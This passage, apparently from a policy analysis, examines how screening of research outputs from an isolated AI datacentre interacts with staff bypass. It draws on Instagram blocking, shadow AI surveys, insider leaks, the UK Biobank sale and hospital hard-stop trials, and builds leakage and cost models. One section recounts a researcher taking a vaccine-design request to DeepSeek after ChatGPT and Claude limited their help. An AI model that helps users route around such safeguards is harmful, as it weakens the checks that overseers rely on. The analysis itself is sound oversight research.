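The average number of people in the sample who posted on Instagram each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure. One VPN app rose from 1,229th to sixth place in the download rankings within a day. The rate at which people on the mainland opened Twitter accounts rose by more than 600%. Views of blocked Wikipedia pages also rose sharply, including views of pages about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown, which was not in the news that week.

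Most of the new Twitter users apparently hadn't joined for politics. Almost 80% of the first accounts they followed were in the arts, entertainment or sport, and only 1% of their first ten posts mentioned politics in Hong Kong, compared with 3% for existing users. By the second day they mentioned it about as often as everyone else. Roughly six times the normal number of people joined Twitter in the week after the Instagram block. When the dissident Liu Xiaobo died in 2017, about three times as many people from that week discussed him on Twitter as normal sign-ups would predict, so each new user was less likely than usual to take up politics.

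The timing of the rise and the comparison with Hong Kong make it fairly convincing that the block caused it, rather than interest in the protests. Twitter use on the mainland hardly changed during the first two days of protest, and it did not jump in Hong Kong, where the block didn't apply. The Wikipedia figures are weaker evidence because they include readers outside China. People who tag their location may also differ from those who don't.

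The block also partly worked, since Instagram lost nearly half its daily users in the sample. Events other than a new block can also lead people to look for a way round censorship. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, link another rise in circumvention to the pandemic.

### How far citizens resemble operators

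The political scientists expect a gateway effect mainly when a block is sudden, when people can't easily replace what they have lost, and when they are unlikely to be punished for getting round it. The second condition fits a datacentre well, because an operator's own result is hard to replace. How sudden the block is depends on management. Screening from the datacentre's first day interrupts no habits, but making the screen much stricter overnight could leave many operators with half-finished projects they can no longer send out.

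The biggest difference is that China did not punish people for using VPNs at the time, whereas an operator could be fired for bypassing the screen. Anyone with a phone could also install a VPN in minutes, while a route out of an isolated datacentre should be much harder to find. We therefore can't use the share of users who stayed on Instagram to estimate the share of operators who would bypass the screen.

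Citizens also used their VPNs to read material other people had written, while operators would be releasing their own. The new VPN users presumably explored out of curiosity, and operators would more likely extend their use of a side channel to save time. But a VPN and a side channel both work whatever the content, and that similarity matters most here. The study supports the claim that people who acquire such a tool for an innocent purpose will use it for others, though it can't show how many would do so at work.

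### What managers say about shadow AI

For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 people from 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy and water services. Most were executives, senior managers or heads of digital technology. Participants from 26 of the organisations described shadow AI as common, and one participant estimated that 80 or 90% of people used it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft documents, look things up or get help with code.

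Staff used unapproved tools because they saved time and were often free. Approved tools also arrived slowly, partly because some organisations planned their spending four or five years ahead. Most of the reasons for using unapproved tools had little to do with harmless work being blocked. One participant said that staff were already using ChatGPT by the time policies arrived.

Participants doubted that blocking could end the practice, because staff have their own phones and computers. Several thought a ban would push the use onto those devices, where, as one put it, "we can't see it at all". Many of the organisations preferred to monitor the use and talk to staff about it.

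The one organisation that reported no shadow AI credited early, comprehensive blocking. It may be right, because staff who never got used to a tool had no habit to give up, which would fit the finding that sudden blocks provoke the most evasion. But a complete ban is also the policy most likely to make people hide what they do, and we can't tell from an interview with a manager whether staff avoided the tools or hid their use.

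Many of the organisations had introduced an approved alternative, usually Microsoft Copilot. Participants thought this reduced the risk, but staff kept using public tools as well, particularly when they found the approved one lacking. Approved alternatives might also reduce bypass of screening, but this experience suggests they would not remove every side channel.

Interview participants also described use spreading to material that nobody had assessed. One said staff used approved tools, on data they were allowed to see, for purposes the organisation had never reviewed. Another organisation found a huge volume of documents going into ChatGPT, and a third reported a privacy breach involving code that contained personal information. A fourth said its leak-detection software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, though many may have been false alarms.

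Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues received funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, so they had no product to sell. But they heard from leaders describing other people's behaviour, so they may have missed much of what ordinary staff did. One participant said their organisation's sensitive systems were "quite locked down" and run by a few well-trained people. An isolated datacentre is more like those systems than the offices where most of the shadow AI use occurred.

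### Survey figures and their originals

Surveys cover many more people but give less detail about their reasons. Canale and Soulis report that 44% of employees in a 2025 survey admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. The survey, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), covered more than 48,000 members of the public in 47 countries (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). The workplace findings are based on more than 32,000 workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*).

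That is still a large sample, but the 44% could include both an engineer who uploads confidential designs and a clerk who asks a banned chatbot to tidy up an email. The figure also doesn't show that anyone's harmless work had been blocked first. In the same survey, 70% used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer. These figures add up to 112%, so at least 12% used both, and the lack of an approved tool can't fully explain why those people used public ones.

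The university carried out the survey with KPMG, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Canale and Soulis cite other common figures from Microsoft, IBM and Gartner, which have an even more direct interest because they sell products or advice that a company worried about shadow AI might buy.

| Figure | Original | Whom it describes | Related business |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% bring their own AI tools to work | Microsoft and LinkedIn, 2024 | People who already use AI at work | Microsoft sells Copilot |
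| One in five reported a breach involving shadow AI | IBM, 2025 | Organisations that had suffered a breach | IBM sells security products |
| 75% will acquire, modify or create technology outside IT's view by 2027 | Gartner forecast | Employees | Gartner advises IT departments |

A figure from a source with a commercial interest can still be right, but the interest is a reason to check whom the figure describes. Microsoft's 78% is a share of the office and other knowledge workers who used AI. Since 75% of these workers used AI, it amounts to about 59% of the whole group. IBM's one in five is a share of organisations that had already suffered a breach. Canale and Soulis make this clear in their introduction, but later write that one organisation in five suffered a breach due to shadow AI, which sounds like a share of all organisations. Their paper also presents a shadow AI detector that they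 built, although the software is open-source.

### Taking the task to another AI system

A blocked researcher may be able to use another AI system for the same task instead of getting the file out. In 2026 a vaccine researcher described trying to respond to a Nigerian government call for vaccines against Lassa fever, a viral disease that had resurged in the country. The researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help choosing parts of the virus that a vaccine could target. ChatGPT and Claude treated some of the request as sensitive and limited their help. DeepSeek gave much more help, and the researcher used it to finish the design and prepare for laboratory work.

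The researcher supports safeguards in principle, but asks what a refusal achieves when another system will answer. Here, refusals apparently moved the work to another company's model without preventing it. The companies with stricter safeguards also lost the chance to see how the project developed. DeepSeek's model refused few of the dangerous questions in the benchmark by Marshall and colleagues, so someone with a harmful project might find it just as helpful. It was also the only system that every organisation in the Australian interviews had blocked, on government advice.

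This is one person's account, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often. Nobody appears to have checked the requests or confirmed that the refusals were mistakes, and the researcher may have tried all three systems from the start instead of turning to DeepSeek after the others refused.

Substitution would work somewhat differently in a datacentre. An operator who puts a question to an outside system bypasses screening only if the question includes something learned from a blocked paper, because a question based on public knowledge releases no unreviewed content. Questions that draw on a blocked paper are likely to be more tempting, since telling the outside system which approach worked could save weeks. The outside system would also need to be good enough. Public models may be unable to reproduce the hardest results from a datacentre built for unusually capable agents, but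 they might well manage the routine work that makes up most wrong blocks.

If a virology group moved half its tasks outside the screened system, the screen would wrongly block fewer tasks even though it was no more accurate, and reviewers could see less of the group's research.

### The Pentagon and Signal

People also use unapproved channels when nothing has blocked them. On 15 March 2025 the US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, used his own phone to send plans for air strikes in Yemen to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. He listed aircraft types, launch times and strike times two to four hours before the strikes. The group had 19 members, including a journalist whom the National Security Advisor had invited by mistake.

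The US Department of Defense's Office of Inspector General (2025) found that some of this information matched an email that military commanders had classified as secret. Hegseth said he had written an unclassified summary with no details that would endanger troops. The office accepted that he had the authority to declassify the information, but concluded that he had broken the department's rule against sending non-public information through an unapproved app and created a risk to the mission and to pilots.

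Hegseth was in a secure room at his home, with several approved ways to communicate and two aides to operate them. Nobody had wrongly withheld the information from him or made him wait for a review. Convenience is the most likely explanation, but he declined an interview and the watchdog did not establish a motive.

The case also shows how an unapproved channel leaves records incomplete. The app automatically deleted some messages before the department copied them, so investigators had to rely partly on the transcript that the journalist's magazine, The Atlantic, published. In a datacentre, security staff might likewise have to reconstruct a leak from whatever the recipients kept.

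The watchdog called the episode one instance of a department-wide problem. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviews seven earlier reports and finds several reasons why staff used unapproved systems. Some thought the apps looked secure. Some had to work from home during the pandemic before their offices were ready for it. The Air Force had not given a team in Romania the approved equipment it needed, and commands elsewhere had official tools that did not meet all their needs for talking to foreign partners. In another case, 4 of a director's 11 subordinates described a perception that the director's app was a way to avoid public-records rules.

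As a reason for using unapproved messaging, missing equipment is more like a wrong block than convenience is, because missing equipment and wrong blocks both leave staff with legitimate work and no workable approved way to finish it. But supplying the equipment would solve the first problem without any change to screening. No one knows how common each reason is. When the watchdog asked for a department-wide assessment of how many staff used unapproved messaging, the responsible office said it could not do one, partly because of privacy concerns.

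### Separating wrong blocks from convenience

The Instagram study isolates the effect of a block better than any of the workplace evidence, because it compares people before and after the block and includes a place where the block did not apply. But the government deliberately blocked everyone on the mainland at once, so the study can't show whether people react more strongly when they think a block is a mistake. The vaccine researcher did think a block was a mistake, but is only one person. The interviews and the workplace survey mainly show that people like tools that are easy to get and work well.

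To test whether wrong blocks lead staff to use side channels, researchers would need to compare people who have the same tools and deadlines but whose harmless work is blocked at different rates. An update to the screen could provide that comparison. For example, it might halve the false-positive rate for virology and leave the rate for chemistry unchanged. If virologists then used side channels less and chemists did not, the drop in wrong blocks would be the likely cause.

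Anthropic made a change of this kind when it retrained the biology filter for Claude Fable 5. Records of which biologists had moved to other AI systems, and how many returned, would show whether better accuracy brings people back. No such figures appear to be public. If most of those who left stayed away, wrong blocks might still explain why they left, but habit or convenience would better explain why they didn't return.

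## Insider removal of material

An insider is someone who misuses access that an organisation gave them. Some insiders remove material to get their work done, and some because they feel the organisation has treated them badly. Others act for money, for a cause or for a foreign state. These motives can overlap, and some people, like Jack Teixeira, who apparently wanted to impress his friends, have other motives.

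Frequent false positives probably make staff much more likely to remove material so they can get their work done. False positives may also make removal over a grievance slightly more common, but they do little to explain spying or theft for money. However, they can make all of these harder to notice, because a thief's activity looks less unusual when honest colleagues also take files out without review.

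### The NSA developer who worked from home

Nghia Pho joined the US National Security Agency (NSA) in April 2006 as a developer in Tailored Access Operations, a unit that gathers intelligence from foreign computer networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Pleads Guilty to Willful Retention of National Defense Information*. Between 2010 and March 2015 he took home top-secret material on paper and in digital form. The BayNet, citing his plea agreement, reported that he kept it in several places in his house and knew he was not permitted to. In 2018 a judge sentenced him to 66 months in prison, according to the department's *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Over 5 Years in Federal Prison*.

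Pho told the court that he wanted to work from home and earn a promotion as he neared retirement, according to the Associated Press' *Md. ex-NSA worker sentenced for taking secret documents home* (2018). He had an obvious reason to offer an innocent explanation, but he pleaded guilty to keeping the material, not to passing it on, and FindLaw reports that the judge found sentencing difficult because there was no proof of malicious intent.

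The harm was serious anyway. UPI (2018) reported that John Demers, a senior Justice Department official, said Pho had put intelligence capabilities at risk and made some of them unusable. Dark Reading's *Ex-NSA Developer Gets 5 1/2-Year Prison Sentence* (2018) reports that hackers working for the Russian state broke into Pho's computer in October 2014, after he installed what appeared to be pirated software, and stole NSA hacking tools. If this trade publication is right, a foreign state obtained the tools without recruiting anyone.

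Pho could use the material at the office, but he wanted it at home. Nobody had wrongly blocked his work, and a more accurate check at the exit would not have changed what he wanted. An operator who can read results only inside an isolated datacentre may also want to use them elsewhere. Isolation therefore creates some pressure to remove files even if the screen never makes a mistake, and wrong blocks add to that pressure.

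Pho's case also weakens the assumption that honest staff will take out only harmless files. He knew the material was secret and kept taking it for about five years. An operator might likewise take out a hazardous file because the project needs it.

False positives could produce many more removals of this kind. In the earlier case of 1,000 weekly outputs, the screen wrongly blocks about 50 files a week. If operators bypassed the screen to remove one in ten of those, they would take out about 260 harmless files a year. The one-in-ten rate is invented, but even at a much lower rate, a group of 20 operators would regularly bypass the screen.

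### Grievance and unfair treatment

Suppose a reviewer holds a paper on the liver for nine days without explanation, then releases a similar paper from another group in one day. The operator may conclude that the reviewer is biased. An operator who only wants to meet a deadline will take the held paper, but one who wants revenge might take whatever would embarrass the organisation most.

There appears to be no study of whether staff take revenge when their research is wrongly blocked. The nearest evidence is a survey on workplace monitoring by Posey and colleagues (2011), *When Computer Monitoring Backfires*. Employees who felt that monitoring invaded their privacy tended to see their employer as unjust, and a sense of injustice was associated with more computer abuse, meaning deliberate misuse of an employer's systems or data.

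A survey of this kind can't easily show whether close monitoring and a sense of unfairness came before the abuse or after it. Employers may monitor people more closely where abuse is already common, and employees who have broken a rule may then decide that it was unfair. People may also be reluctant to admit what they have done.

Thiel and colleagues, in *Stripped of Agency*, added an experiment, which better addresses the question of order. Participants who were told they were being monitored cheated more than those who were not. Thiel and colleagues attribute this to monitored people feeling less responsible for their own conduct. Fair treatment appeared to weaken the effect. But cheating on a task in a study is very different from removing dangerous research, and participants did not risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted.

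If that explanation is right, it applies to accurate screens too. Operators who expect the screen to catch anything dangerous may stop asking whether a file is dangerous. The link with unfairness is more specific to false positives, but it depends on what operators think of the decision. A wrong block that the reviewer explains and corrects within a day may cause less resentment than a correct one that nobody explains.

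Removals out of grievance are also likely to be rare. If each of the 20 operators had a one in 1,000 chance each year of removing material for this reason, the chance that at least one would do so is about 2% a year. If wrong blocks doubled each operator's risk, that chance would rise to about 4%. Such removals would still be far less frequent than the 260 removals for work, although someone who wanted to cause damage would choose files for the damage they could do.

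The CERT Division, a computer security group at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied how employers might reduce such risks. *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (Moore and colleagues, 2016) argues that organisations rely heavily on restricting, monitoring and punishing staff, and that too much of this can make the threat worse. It recommends adding positive incentives, which give staff reasons to want to protect the organisation, such as interesting work, good relations with colleagues and a sense that the organisation supports them.

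This was exploratory work, and its evidence was mainly correlational. A well-managed organisation may both treat staff well and have better security, so an effect of the security could be mistaken for an effect of the treatment. The argument is still useful for a datacentre because it concerns how managers treat people, which they can change without making the screen any less strict, for example by apologising for a wrong block.

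### Money, ideology and foreign states

Someone who joins a datacentre to steal from it, or who is paid by a foreign intelligence service, already has a motive before the screen blocks anything. They may prefer the files that the screen blocks correctly, because those could do the most harm. Even if the screen never blocked harmless work, those files would still be blocked and the person would still have a motive to steal them.

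Wrong blocks could still contribute indirectly. A recruiter may look for staff with complaints, such as an operator whose work is always late because of the screening. An operator who has already taken out harmless files is also open to blackmail, because they could lose their job if exposed. Both routes are plausible, but a recruiter could exploit debt, a failed promotion or an affair in the same way, even if the screening produced no false positives.

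An organisation that discovers this kind of theft shouldn't assume that strict screening drove the thief to it, because such thefts sometimes happen where there is no screening.

### Health records for sale

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds health and genetic data from about 500,000 volunteers. In April 2026, sellers offered some of that data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. The charity's failure was to let approved researchers download their results without anyone checking the contents, so the sellers were not bypassing a check that wrongly blocked harmless work.

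From 2012 researchers could download the data, without names or addresses, if they agreed to delete it when their project ended. The charity later built a cloud platform where they could analyse the data without downloading it, and in 2024 made this the normal way to access the data. It marked its data files so that researchers could not download them. Researchers could still download their analyses, which journals require for publication.

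According to the charity's oversight committee (UK Biobank, 2026), researchers were trained on a rule against putting individual participants' records into files labelled as results, but no check of the outputs enforced it. The committee believes that in all three cases the people involved altered the data and then exported it.

The platform's lack of output checking was already known. In March, the campaign group medConfidential had remarked that the platform seemed to have none (*Annex 4 UK Biobank*, 2026). In 2025, UK Biobank had agreed with the government and NHS England that family doctors' records would stay off the platform until a check existed. It was already buying an automated one.

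An anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed a warning on 14 April. Over the next three days, staff went through more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants.

One seller offered records on all 500,000 volunteers. Staff posed as a possible buyer, obtained screenshots and traced the data to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The lead researcher there said a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a registered colleague's login to export the data. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital said a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account.

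The committee could not fully explain the other listing. A screenshot in it matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. But the dataset that Beijing Chao-Yang obtained from the seller matched a different project, at Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned the hospitals in the other two cases, and also banned Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union while it continued to investigate.

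HDR UK's *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident* repeats ministers' view that accredited institutions accessed the data legitimately and that somebody then misused it. This is a fair description of the hospitals, which had approval, but not of the two people who got in through somebody else's account. An output check might have stopped their files, but the platform had already failed to verify their identities.

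The committee relied heavily on what the hospitals told it and could verify little independently. It did not know who the sellers were or what motivated them. A listing suggests that they wanted money, but they could have had other reasons as well.

UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data before Alibaba removed the listings, and it knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without their cooperation. This is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove that the data are safe. GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci* describes a test by The Guardian in which journalists found a consenting volunteer's record in an earlier leak using only the volunteer's month and year of birth and the details of a major operation.

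### The closure and delayed reopening

UK Biobank closed the platform at the government's request. On 23 April, Murray (2026) told Parliament in *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons* that access would stay paused until a technical solution prevented such downloads. The charity first planned to have an automated check around the end of 2026, according to Digital Health's *Health data from UK Biobank listed for sale on Chinese website*. By June the oversight committee expected the check in early 2027, with people reviewing files by hand until then.

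Rory Collins, the charity's chief executive, then announced a phased reopening from September. Collins (2026) told researchers in *UKB-RAP* that at first they could analyse data but not download any results. A manual check with "only limited capacity" would follow later in the year, and the automated system would eventually let them download all their results. He extended every project by six months to make up for the closure.

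The platform missed its September reopening date. On 14 September a researcher was still asking on the charity's forum whether analysis, at least, could continue. On 22 October Collins said an independent security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, and the charity was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies responsible for national health data. On 13 November, nearly seven months after the closure, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) still described the reopening as a future event. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a discussion on 16 December of a "staged reopening", but gives no date for the reopening itself.

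More than 20,000 researchers lost access, according to SC Media. The new platform will require two-factor authentication, which should make a borrowed password less useful unless its owner also supplies the second proof of identity. It will also log people out after 15 minutes without activity. This protects unattended computers but may irritate people who spend all day on the platform, as a similar control did in the clinic described earlier.

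The oversight committee goes too far in saying that an output check should make a repeat of the incident impossible, because a reviewer can miss records inside a complicated file. But the check should be much more effective against the removal of a table covering 500,000 people than against that of a short scientific result, because a table that large can leave only as a file.

UK Biobank has had too little screening, but manual checking may delay harmless results. For illustration, if each of 20,000 researchers asked to release one file a month and each check took half an hour, the checks would take 10,000 hours a month and require more than 60 full-time reviewers. With fewer reviewers, harmless results would wait, and researchers would have a reason to avoid screening. This has not happened yet.

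Old copies of the data add to the risk. Some researchers downloaded records before 2024, and SC Media reports that the charity is still barring some people who have not removed participant data from their private code repositories. A researcher who can't get results off the platform may be more tempted to keep such a copy. The barred researchers may instead have forgotten about theirs.

### How harmless bypass hides theft

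Suppose the datacentre's security staff could detect every unreviewed removal of content. With 260 harmless removals a year and one malicious one, about 0.4% of the removals they detected would be malicious. If each took four hours to investigate, staff would need more than 1,000 hours a year to be sure of examining the malicious one. With a tenth as many harmless removals, they would need just over 100 hours.

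Wrong blocks also cause a base-rate problem for the people looking for thieves, because staff who bypass the screen with harmless work add to the removals that must be investigated. The share of removals that are thefts is calculated in the same way as the screen's precision. Investigators who have checked 50 removals and found only a late paper behind each one may well give the next removal less attention.

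When UK Biobank searched Xianyu, staff had to examine more than 160 listings to find three that appeared to offer participant records. A company working for the charity later obtained five datasets linked to listings, and four of them contained only public statistics. Most of the other listings offered legitimate services or public data, so they were not cases of harmless bypass, but they made the serious listings harder to find, as harmless bypass does.

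The charity also had a long history of accidental leaks. Journals and funders increasingly ask scientists to publish their code, and some UK Biobank researchers posted participant data along with it. According to GeekWeek, the charity sent about 80 legal requests for removal between July and December 2025, which led to the deletion of hundreds of repositories. An organisation that finds its data online this often has less reason to suspect theft each time, though there is no sign that this delayed the discovery of the Xianyu listings.

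Routine bypass also gives a thief a believable excuse. A paper found outside the datacentre with no entry in the release log needs an explanation if everyone uses the approved route, but it is weak evidence of theft if half of the group's papers have no entry. If security staff question an operator, the operator can claim to have skipped screening because the queue was nine days long, and the manager may confirm the delay.

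Shared logins hide who did something as well as what they did. An operator might lend a login to a new colleague who is still waiting for access. The favour may be harmless, but the log then records the colleague's actions under the operator's name. In the two explained UK Biobank cases, analysts traced the data to a hospital by matching it to an approved project, but they relied on the hospital to tell them who had exported it.

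Colleagues may also choose not to report what they see, as some did in Teixeira's unit. An operator who has used the same side channel as the thief has a particular reason to stay quiet, because an investigation could expose them both.

One disadvantage of a popular side channel for a thief is that more people know about it. One of them may talk, or security staff may discover it while investigating something minor, so a careful spy might avoid it. But closing the channel will not stop operators from bypassing the screen if it still blocks as much harmless work, because they will have the same reason to open another.

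The warning about Xianyu came from a researcher, not from the platform's records. UK Biobank later obtained logs going back to mid-2024, but the oversight committee expected the review to take some time and warned that the logs might be incomplete. A datacentre with a complete release log would be better placed to investigate, provided that the log covered almost all honest work.

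## How strict the screen should be

A stricter screen catches more hazardous outputs, but it usually blocks more harmless ones too. If these extra mistakes lead enough staff to bypass the screen, more hazardous work could get out than with a milder one.

### A model of leakage

A hazardous output can get out because the screen misses it or because staff bypass the screen. Let N be the number of outputs per week, p the share that are hazardous, s the screen's sensitivity, and h the share of hazardous outputs for which staff bypass the screen.

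Suppose staff decide before they submit anything. They take out hNp hazardous outputs without submitting them and submit the other (1 − h)Np, of which the screen misses a share 1 − s. The average number of hazardous outputs that leave each week is then:

L = Np[(1 − h)(1 − s) + h]

Now suppose that staff submit everything and act only after a block. The screen misses (1 − s)Np hazardous outputs and blocks sNp, and staff take out a share h of the blocked ones. That gives L = Np[(1 − s) + hs]. Both expressions simplify to the same formula:

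L = Np[1 − s(1 − h)]

If the screen would catch a share s of hazardous outputs, and staff take out a share h of those anyway, the share of hazardous outputs that stays inside is s(1 − h).

The two cases match exactly only if staff are as likely to skip the screen for files it would catch as for files it would miss. If they mostly skip it for files they expect it to block, more hazardous work gets out than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that reviewers never release a hazardous file the screen has flagged.

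Five of the 1,000 weekly outputs in the earlier case are hazardous. The table compares three settings of one screen that differ only in how readily the screen flags a file. All the rates are invented for illustration.

| Setting | Wrong blocks a week (false-positive rate) | Sensitivity (s) | Share taken round the screen (h) | Hazardous outputs leaving a week (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 10 (1%) | 80% | 2% | 1.08 |
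| Moderate | 50 (5%) | 95% | 5% | 0.49 |
| Strict | 199 (20%) | 99% | 25% | 1.29 |

All three settings are much better than no screen, which would let out all five hazardous files. But the strict setting lets out more than twice as much hazardous work as the moderate one, and slightly more than the lenient one, although it misses only one in 100 of the hazardous files that it checks.

The strict screen does better than the moderate one only if staff bypass it with less than about 8.8% of hazardous outputs. Even with 100% sensitivity, it would do worse than the moderate screen if staff bypassed it with more than 9.75%. Moving from the lenient screen to the moderate one raises sensitivity by 15 percentage points, compared with four from moderate to strict, so bypassing can increase more before it cancels the benefit. The moderate screen would still do better than the lenient one if the share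 of hazardous outputs that bypass screening rose from 2% to 17%.

These figures assume that staff are as willing to bypass the screen for a hazardous file as for a harmless one. If good judgement cut h to a fifth of its value, to 1% under the moderate screen and 5% under the strict one, about 0.30 hazardous outputs a week would get out under each screen.

Making the same screen more sensitive blocks more harmless work, which gives staff more reason to bypass it. A more accurate screen could catch more hazardous files without blocking more harmless ones, so staff would have no new reason to avoid it.

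### A hospital trial of a near-absolute block

There appears to be no trial comparing strict and mild screening of research outputs, but a team at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial of something similar. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes how the team blocked orders for warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both drugs are much more likely to bleed. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who prescribed both, but some carried on.

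In August 2006 the team randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two hospitals either to the existing phone calls or to a new alert that stopped the order. A blocked clinician could phone the pharmacy, or could get past the alert without speaking to anyone by entering in its window that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The team counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians did not reorder after 57% of the 194 alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% of the 148 occasions in the control group when the same alert would have appeared. The block was most effective in its first three months and steadily less effective after that, but the two groups still differed at the end.

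The block also delayed treatment that patients needed. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not receive it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that its ethics board stopped the study after six of the planned seven months. The board had at first been so sure the block would work that it doubted whether it was ethical to leave the control group without it.

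The evidence that the block injured patients is weaker than Brian Strom's claim that it "actually hurt people", quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* The patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The team also couldn't say whether preventing the dangerous combination did more good than the delays did harm, because that would have required examining the records of patients who received both drugs.

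The trial gives some support to strict blocks. Clinicians could have gotten past the block by falsely giving pneumonia as the reason, but they gave that reason for only seven of the 194 alerts, and some or all of those may have been truthful. If people commonly lied to get past blocks, that reason should have appeared more often, though some clinicians may not have known that it would work.

But the clinicians rarely met the block. Only 55 of the 985 in that group triggered it, an average of about three or four times each in six months. In the 1,000-output case, an operator meets about that many wrong blocks in ten days under the moderate setting. The clinicians could also get approval to pass the block with one phone call, whereas an operator may wait days for a review. The trial is fairly good evidence that people obey a block that is rare and quick to appeal, but little evidence of whether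 they would obey one that is frequent and slow to appeal.

### Reviews of other hospital blocks

*Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviews research on hard stops, which are alerts that prevent an action completely or allow it only if somebody else overrides them. The second kind closely resembles output screening, where only a reviewer can release a blocked file.

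According to TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, most of the 32 articles in the review reported improvements. Four studies compared hard stops directly with alerts that clinicians could override by giving a reason. Three favoured the hard stop, and the fourth, on renewing orders to restrain patients, found no difference. None compared how often the two kinds of alert harmed patients.

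Of the ten studies that reported how users reacted, three found poor acceptance. In one, a hard stop required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy when they used a template for their notes. Doctors said they avoided the template because of it, and they recorded the purpose no more often than before. An operator who avoids submitting files to the screen is doing much the same thing, and a stricter screen won't catch those files.

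In another study, the researchers suspected that users entered false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. Operators who disguised a file's content would similarly make the screen less sensitive than it had been in testing. In the remaining study, many clinicians completed a compulsory pain assessment in the quickest way, even when this produced contradictory notes.

Hard stops were more popular where hospitals involved users, redesigned the alerts repeatedly and responded quickly to complaints. One study suggested that users accepted hard stops because they rarely encountered them. This is the closest these studies come to linking the frequency of blocks to people's willingness to comply, but the study offered this explanation after the fact and didn't compare different frequencies.

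A broader review, *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covered 69 studies of alerts, including alerts that clinicians could dismiss. Almost all the studies reported better prescribing. The review highlights the delays in the Pennsylvania trial and a rise in surgical infections after another hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of antibiotics. Such harm may be uncommon, but a study that measures only prescribing won't detect it.

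Strict blocks therefore did better in the hospital evidence than you might expect from the invented figures for the strict screen. But that evidence mostly covers narrow rules about particular drugs or forms. A computer can tell whether a patient is already taking warfarin far more reliably than it can tell whether a long paper on a virus is hazardous, so a hospital can often be strict without blocking much that is harmless.

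### Treating availability as a second goal

Comparing screens only by how much hazardous work gets out would ignore the harm done by a wrong block unless somebody bypassed it. Security specialists usually give an organisation at least two goals, confidentiality (keeping information from people who shouldn't have it) and availability (letting people use the information they need).

*Modelling the human and technological costs and benefits of USB memory stick security* (Beautement, Coles and colleagues, 2009) compares a company's choice about memory stick security with a central bank's choice of interest rate. Raising interest rates can reduce inflation but may also increase unemployment, so the bank has to decide how much of one to accept in order to reduce the other. Similarly, a company can spend money on preventing leaks from memory sticks or on making sure that employees can get the information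 they need. The paper's model uses data about how employees of a financial services company used memory sticks.

For a datacentre, the total weekly cost of a screen could be written as:

C = HL + DW

H is the harm from one hazardous release, D is the harm from one wrong block, and W is the number of wrong blocks a week. If two screens let out equal amounts of hazardous work, the one with fewer wrong blocks is better. When staff judge well, the moderate and strict screens both allow 0.30 hazardous releases, but the strict one blocks about 150 more harmless files a week, so total harm is lower with the moderate one.

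The comparison with a central bank is less helpful for deciding what to do next. A central bank gets regular inflation figures and can change its interest rate if they are too high, but a datacentre has no regular figure for L. Hazardous files are not labelled as hazardous when they leave, whether the screen misses them or staff take them out.

### A model of training and enforcement

An organisation can also try to reduce bypass directly. *Security Circumvention* (Dey, Ghoshal and Lahiri, 2018) models an organisation that first decides whether to introduce a stricter control and how much to invest in training and enforcement. Each user then bypasses the control if the benefit exceeds the expected penalty and guilt plus the effort of learning how to bypass it. The earlier inequality did not include this effort.

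Users differ in this net benefit. In the model, it is spread evenly around an average of c − y, where c is the average without any enforcement and y is the level of enforcement. Training, x, leaves the average alone but narrows the spread, because better-informed users make fewer mistakes about the costs and benefits. If α measures how widely users differ without training, the share who bypass the control is:

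k = 1/2 + (1 + x)(c − y) / (2α)

A control that nobody bypasses has a value of 1. Bypass reduces that value by μk, where k is the bypass share and μ measures how damaging bypass is. Training and enforcement also cost money. Dey and colleagues draw their graphs with c = −1/3, α = 2 and μ = 3. With no training or enforcement, those values give a bypass share of about 42% and a total value of −0.25, so the organisation would do better without the control.

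Bypass can make a control worse than useless because it can create new risks. Dey and colleagues give the example of a company that blocks risky websites. Employees who reach those sites through an outside VPN still face the risk from the sites, and they also face a new one from the VPN provider. A side channel out of a datacentre can add risks in the same way, since the organisation that runs it may read or lose whatever passes through it.

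The model has three possible outcomes:

- If training or enforcement is cheap enough, the organisation introduces the control and prevents all bypass.
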